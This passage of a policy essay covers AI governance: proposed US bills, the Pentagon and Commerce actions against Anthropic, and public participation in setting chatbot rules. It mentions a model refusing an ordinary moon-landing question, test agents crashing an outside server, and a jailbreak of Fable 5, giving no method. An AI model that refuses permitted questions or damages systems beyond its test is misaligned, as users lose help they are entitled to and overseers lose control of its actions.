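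The MONITOR Act's approval rule would give stronger protection when a company releases a model, but by then it may be too late, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also let the government require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automating that research. Rep. Sara Jacobs said the aim was that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act draft best fits the dangers that employees described to Axios in November.

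Its biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a developer could go through three generations of models before the main rules applied.

Any bill also needs either the signature of a president who dislikes restrictions on the industry or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate for an override, but the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

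### Anthropic's limits on military use

The executive branch had already used older laws against Anthropic twice in 2026. The first dispute began because Anthropic, when it sold Claude to the Defense Department, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

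Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". Claude had also refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov for more national security work but kept its two limits. After another disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation, officials worried that the model might fail commanders when they needed it.

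In February Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government in August. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Lin found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government and could state no reason to think it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

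On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind that designation covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate a system, so the government didn't have to show bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, not for its public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

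Both rulings remain in effect. The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic said it might seek further review.

### Should a contractor's values bind an elected government?

The department has a strong democratic argument. Congress and the courts decide which weapons and surveillance are lawful, and voters can punish the politicians responsible. If Anthropic adds its own limits, unelected people are setting part of the country's defence policy. Amodei has argued that making better decisions would not give autocrats or AI systems the right to govern, and Hegseth could make the same argument against Amodei. Commanders also need to know before an operation starts what their software will refuse to do.

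Anthropic can reply that refusing to help the government do something is different from forbidding it, just as a doctor who won't take part in executions does not abolish the death penalty. Anthropic's refusal also did not leave the military without a frontier model, because OpenAI agreed to supply its own. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its models fail, so its refusal to support autonomous weapons is partly an engineering judgement. And "lawful" is a weak standard where legislators have not considered what AI makes possible. A law written when officers had to read files one by one might permit searches that no legislator would have approved if a machine could read everyone's files.

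These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the government should be free to buy from another supplier and Anthropic should be free to turn down the work. Anthropic's case would be much weaker if it hid its limits, changed them after a sale without warning or were the only possible supplier. The department's case is weakest where it went beyond choosing another supplier and called Anthropic a security risk. That label can frighten off a company's other customers, and it shows competitors what might happen if they refuse too.

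### The export directive

In June the Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models over a different concern. Fable 5 was a public version of the company's most capable model, with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, offered to a limited group of customers, was the same model with some safeguards lifted. A researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

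On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said that the problem was narrow, that other public models had similar weaknesses, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

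Two weeks later the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "future models", according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. OpenAI did so but said this should not become the long-term default, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

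The directive is good evidence that the government can stop a model within days without a new law, but it is a poor example of how to do it. Reddie points out that export controls regulate what crosses a border, while Anthropic's models stay in the United States and foreigners use them online. Officials acted on a warning from Amazon, which owns a large stake in Anthropic but also develops competing models. The warning may have been justified, but the public could not see the evidence. The agreement that ended the ban gave officials influence over future releases without a vote in Congress.

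The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would have required Commerce to state its reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. The July version would have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still have tried to avoid it by claiming a different national security reason.

### Could the trust have changed the outcome?

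The trust is not publicly known to have played a part in either dispute. Its appointees did not yet have a majority on Anthropic's board when the first dispute began in February. They had one by June, but the board could not have lifted an export control.

A trust can affect only the company's side of such a conflict. If Amodei had wanted to drop the two military limits to save the contract, directors elected by the trust could have objected, and once they had a majority they could have stopped him. Trustees without shares would have lost no money by holding out. They could also have pressed him to compromise. But Amodei had already refused to give in, so the trust's support would probably have changed little. Neither he nor the trustees could make the department accept his terms.

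Directors can also give way to political pressure. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a personal relationship that had raised security concerns. The board said it did not plan to bring him back, then reinstated him within a week after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its members, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic's trustees don't depend on shareholders for their seats, which should help them resist such pressure, but officials can still require the company to get the government's permission to export its models.

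### Can governments use these powers well?

Government testers usually know less about a frontier model than the people who built it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had no formal authorisation from Congress when a draft bill in June proposed giving it $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 13 hours in the third quarter. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a rule requiring approval before release would only be as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up with every new model.

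But there are only about five frontier developers, so the institute thinks the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Congress could fund this, and evaluators working inside the companies would learn quickly. The government's lack of expertise is also a weak reason to prefer the trust, because the trust's members rely on Anthropic's staff to explain its models.

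Legislators are slow as well. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft ran to 269 pages, and they split it into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to eight House committees. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that the FRONTIER Act took only seven weeks to go from draft to introduced bill. That is quick for Congress, but a bill has no legal force until it is enacted.

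A better reply is that legislators can set an agency's powers in advance, and the agency can then use them within days. States can also act before Congress does. Wiblin argues that California is better placed to act than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree and the president can't veto its laws.

Companies may try to weaken the rules or to win over the regulator, which economists call capture. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic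 called these sensible policies that it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had almost the same damage thresholds, so they do not explain the difference.

Strict rules can also benefit large companies. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that they favour established developers that can afford large legal teams, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by requiring continuous outside assessment only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

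The choice of regulator is harder to defend, because all three bills would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about a major Nvidia customer, though they have not established that the holdings did. Keeping stronger state laws in force is a useful protection, because a company would have to win over several governments instead of one.

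Finally, officials can abuse the power they take from companies. At worst, they could use it to help a head of state stage a coup. Le Pogam complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Lin's ruling makes that concern concrete. If new models needed government approval, an administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could delay the company's next model while approving a friendlier competitor's.

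This danger would remain if companies kept the decisions, since the government acted against Anthropic in February and June under existing laws. A new law could make abuse harder by requiring written reasons, expiry dates and quick appeals. It should also separate the agency that approves models from the departments that buy them, so an official who wants a model for a weapon can't hold up its civilian release until the developer agrees. Public ownership would make that separation much harder, because the same government would own the developer, regulate it and be one of its most powerful customers.

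## Could the public take part in these decisions directly?

In an election, voters have to judge a government's record on AI together with its record on everything else. Developers have asked the public specifically about AI several times since 2023. Participants have had some influence on how chatbots answer questions, but no frontier developer is known to have let the public decide whether to train or release a model.

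### Writing a chatbot's principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. A survey company matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools didn't allow matching by race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.

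Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, such as one that the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant ones.

Software sorted participants into two groups, each made up of people who voted similarly, and the researchers selected statements by their support in both groups rather than by overall popularity. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and the cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Then 80% of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and fails.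 A statement with 90% support in both groups would score 0.81 and pass.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because a large group can't outvote a small one that mostly disagrees. But it doesn't protect a minority scattered across both groups.

Anthropic then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's list of principles and the other on the list Claude used at the time. The lists shared about half their ideas, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models performed about equally well in mathematics and language. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it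 was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The public had real influence over the agenda, since participants wrote most of the statements. But the researchers chose the topic, wrote 21 statements to start the voting and decided which statements were irrelevant. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot couldn't do so. Now that models work as agents and can send emails, whether they should report illegal activity would be one of the more important questions on the list. The exercise was a research project, and its result did not bind Anthropic when it trained its products.

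### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom were in the United States. All could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the ranking, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

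OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches people's views, because the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences and may have agreed with people partly for that reason. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

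Staff and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, the Spec already allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience, and one small change clarified that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI (2025) included the new wording in the Spec that October.

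Many participants also wanted models to tailor political messages to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the danger of political targeting on a huge scale. Many wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

OpenAI was probably right about political targeting. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a letter that helps someone win over a neighbour looks harmless on its own, even though a campaign could do harm by sending ten million of them. But OpenAI controlled every stage. It chose the prompts, generated the answers and made the final decision, and it didn't check with participants that the changes matched what they had meant. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher up in the Spec's hierarchy, which override the rules below them.

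In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released about 15,000 criteria from the same study for what makes a good answer, many of them written by participants. OpenAI labelled the criteria as the participants' views, not its own. Outsiders can use them to see why people disagreed and to test any model. In a follow-up study, people preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so even a detailed record of a group's values only weakly predicts what one person wants.

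OpenAI has since presented collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". This overstates the public's control, because collective alignment is a survey whose results the company can reject.

### Anthropic's invitation

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Then in July, the company asked anyone to send in their hardest questions about AI (*Inviting hard questions*, 2026). It promised to report publicly on what it does in response and to be clear about where it might fall short.

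The agenda is more open than OpenAI's was, because people can ask whatever they like. Anthropic's first example is "Who decides the rules for AI?" But the company chooses which questions to act on, and it has promised only to report its actions, not to follow anyone's advice. The people who send in questions are also not a representative sample.

The invitation was also an advertising campaign. According to The Stable, the agency Mother made it as an extension of Anthropic's "Keep Thinking" brand. Anthropic may sincerely want the questions, but it has an obvious reason to publicise the answers that reflect well on it.

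### Whom do people trust?

Polls avoid self-selection. The largest recent one on this subject comes from Anthropic (2026), which paid YouGov to survey Americans in every state. The table compares it with polls reported by CBS News, the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and, for an earlier view, Axios (*Exclusive poll*, 2023). The questions are paraphrased from these reports.

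| Date | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Do you trust tech executives to regulate AI? | No: 82% |
| November–December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%; federal government 20%; international bodies 20%; state and local government 19%; AI companies 15% |
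| May 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Will US government policy make sure AI is used in appropriate ways? | Certainly or probably not: about two thirds |
| Published October 2026 | US adults, by AP-NORC | How important is it for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | Extremely or very important: about 80% |

Americans don't trust AI companies to make these decisions alone, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering result. But Americans trust the federal government only slightly more, even though 71% of respondents in the same survey wanted it to be involved in developing and regulating AI. These answers are compatible, since people can want government oversight while having a low opinion of the current government.

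The figure for independent experts is limited support for Anthropic's trust. Several trustees are distinguished experts, but respondents might not call them independent because of how they were chosen. Respondents could also trust experts without wanting to vote on AI policy themselves.

Polls mostly record quick reactions. The University of Maryland tried to get more considered answers by first showing people arguments for and against each proposal. After reading them, 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties. This complicates the Defense Department's argument, on democratic grounds, against Anthropic's limits on military use, because an elected government can insist on keeping an option that most voters would give up.

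### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025, OpenAI convened a five-member commission to advise on its philanthropy. Over three months, the commission consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations, all in the United States. In its report, it went well beyond charity and argued that AI was too consequential for private interests to govern (Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit, 2025).

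Some of its ten recommendations concerned control. It called for the nonprofit's directors to put the public mission first, stay independent of the business and accept supervision by the attorneys general. It also called for the nonprofit to record how public input changed its behaviour and to create ways for people to dissent. Other recommendations concerned money, including an emergency fund for community groups and grants for health, housing and education.

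The commission did not propose that the public elect directors or approve models. Under its proposals, communities would have more influence over grants than over the technology that paid for them. The proposals were only advisory, Newsday reported, and in its reply the board thanked the commission but adopted no specific recommendation (OpenAI). OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control that autumn, but the attorneys general had much more influence on that outcome than the commission did.

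### Giving the public a binding say

A citizens' assembly would go further. Organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lot, adjust the group to resemble the population, and pay them to spend several weekends hearing experts who disagree. The members then discuss the evidence and vote. They don't have to raise campaign money or seek re-election, and companies can't lobby them before knowing who they are.

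An assembly has a binding say only if someone promises in advance to act on its conclusions. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia let 160 randomly chosen citizens design a new voting system and promised a referendum on the result. Nearly 58% of voters supported the design, just short of the 60% the government had required. Anthropic could make a similar promise by agreeing not to weaken certain safeguards without an assembly's approval. A law could require the same of every developer.

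The public could also nominate trustees or directors, or elect them, as Altman once suggested. A loose precedent is ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. About 34,000 people voted, but ICANN soon abandoned these elections.

Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies and agreed to be bound by the result if 30% of them took part. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted, nearly 90% of them against the proposed changes, but the threshold was around 300 million. Facebook made the changes, which included ending the votes.

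A worldwide online election for Anthropic's trustees would probably have a tiny turnout, and an organised campaign could win it. It would be better to invite public nominations and let an assembly interview the candidates and choose.

### Secrets, speed and a worldwide public

An assembly deciding whether to release a model might need confidential information, such as how the model could help an attacker. Members could promise secrecy, as jurors sometimes do, but if each of 100 people had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Members would also need a lot of teaching, since Anthropic's researchers had to screen participants even for a discussion of how a chatbot should behave.

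Both problems become much smaller if the assembly sets general rules instead of judging particular models. Ordinary people can decide how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking for faster medical progress, or what evidence a company should have to produce before releasing a model. Outside evaluators with access to the secrets could then judge whether a model meets the standard. An assembly could therefore set thresholds like the one OpenAI itself wrote and applied to Astra.

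The British Columbia assembly took most of a year, so a similar assembly would be too slow to respond to an emergency. But an assembly can set rules for emergencies in advance. For example, it could require a developer to stop testing whenever its agents damage a system outside the test, and to restart only with an outside evaluator's consent. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed that consent to resume its tests after its agents crashed a server in July 2026. Publicly nominated trustees could also respond within days, because there would be only a few of them.

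The hardest of the three difficulties is that the public is worldwide. If everyone affected has a claim to a say, an assembly of Americans is too narrow. But a world assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would have about 35 members from India and China and only four from the United States. Members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak, and Congress is very unlikely to let such a body bind American companies. Anthropic could still bind itself, and a sensible first step would be for several national assemblies to discuss the same question, with the company committed to any safeguard that all of them supported.

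### A share of the money or a share of the control

Companies can give the public money from AI without giving it any power. The commission suggested testing an "AI dividend", a regular payment to residents, in a tribal or rural region where automation had displaced workers. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds non-voting shares, is already worth about $9 for each person alive. The trust, by contrast, has power but no claim on the profits.

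At one of the commission's listening sessions in Southern California, participants argued that OpenAI should help communities govern as well as compensate them. They had a good point, because money can make up for only some harms. Job losses were the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, shared by 64% of Americans, and a dividend would help a truck driver whose job disappears. But it couldn't compensate people killed in an attack that a model had made possible, or restore self-government after a coup.

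Giving people control over AI without giving them money would also leave them financially vulnerable. An assembly might approve a model that benefits most people but puts thousands of translators out of work, and the translators would still need an income.

A dividend could even make the public worse at overseeing AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, and politicians who cut it risk angering voters. A payment that rose with AI companies' profits would give people a new reason to oppose a pause in AI development.
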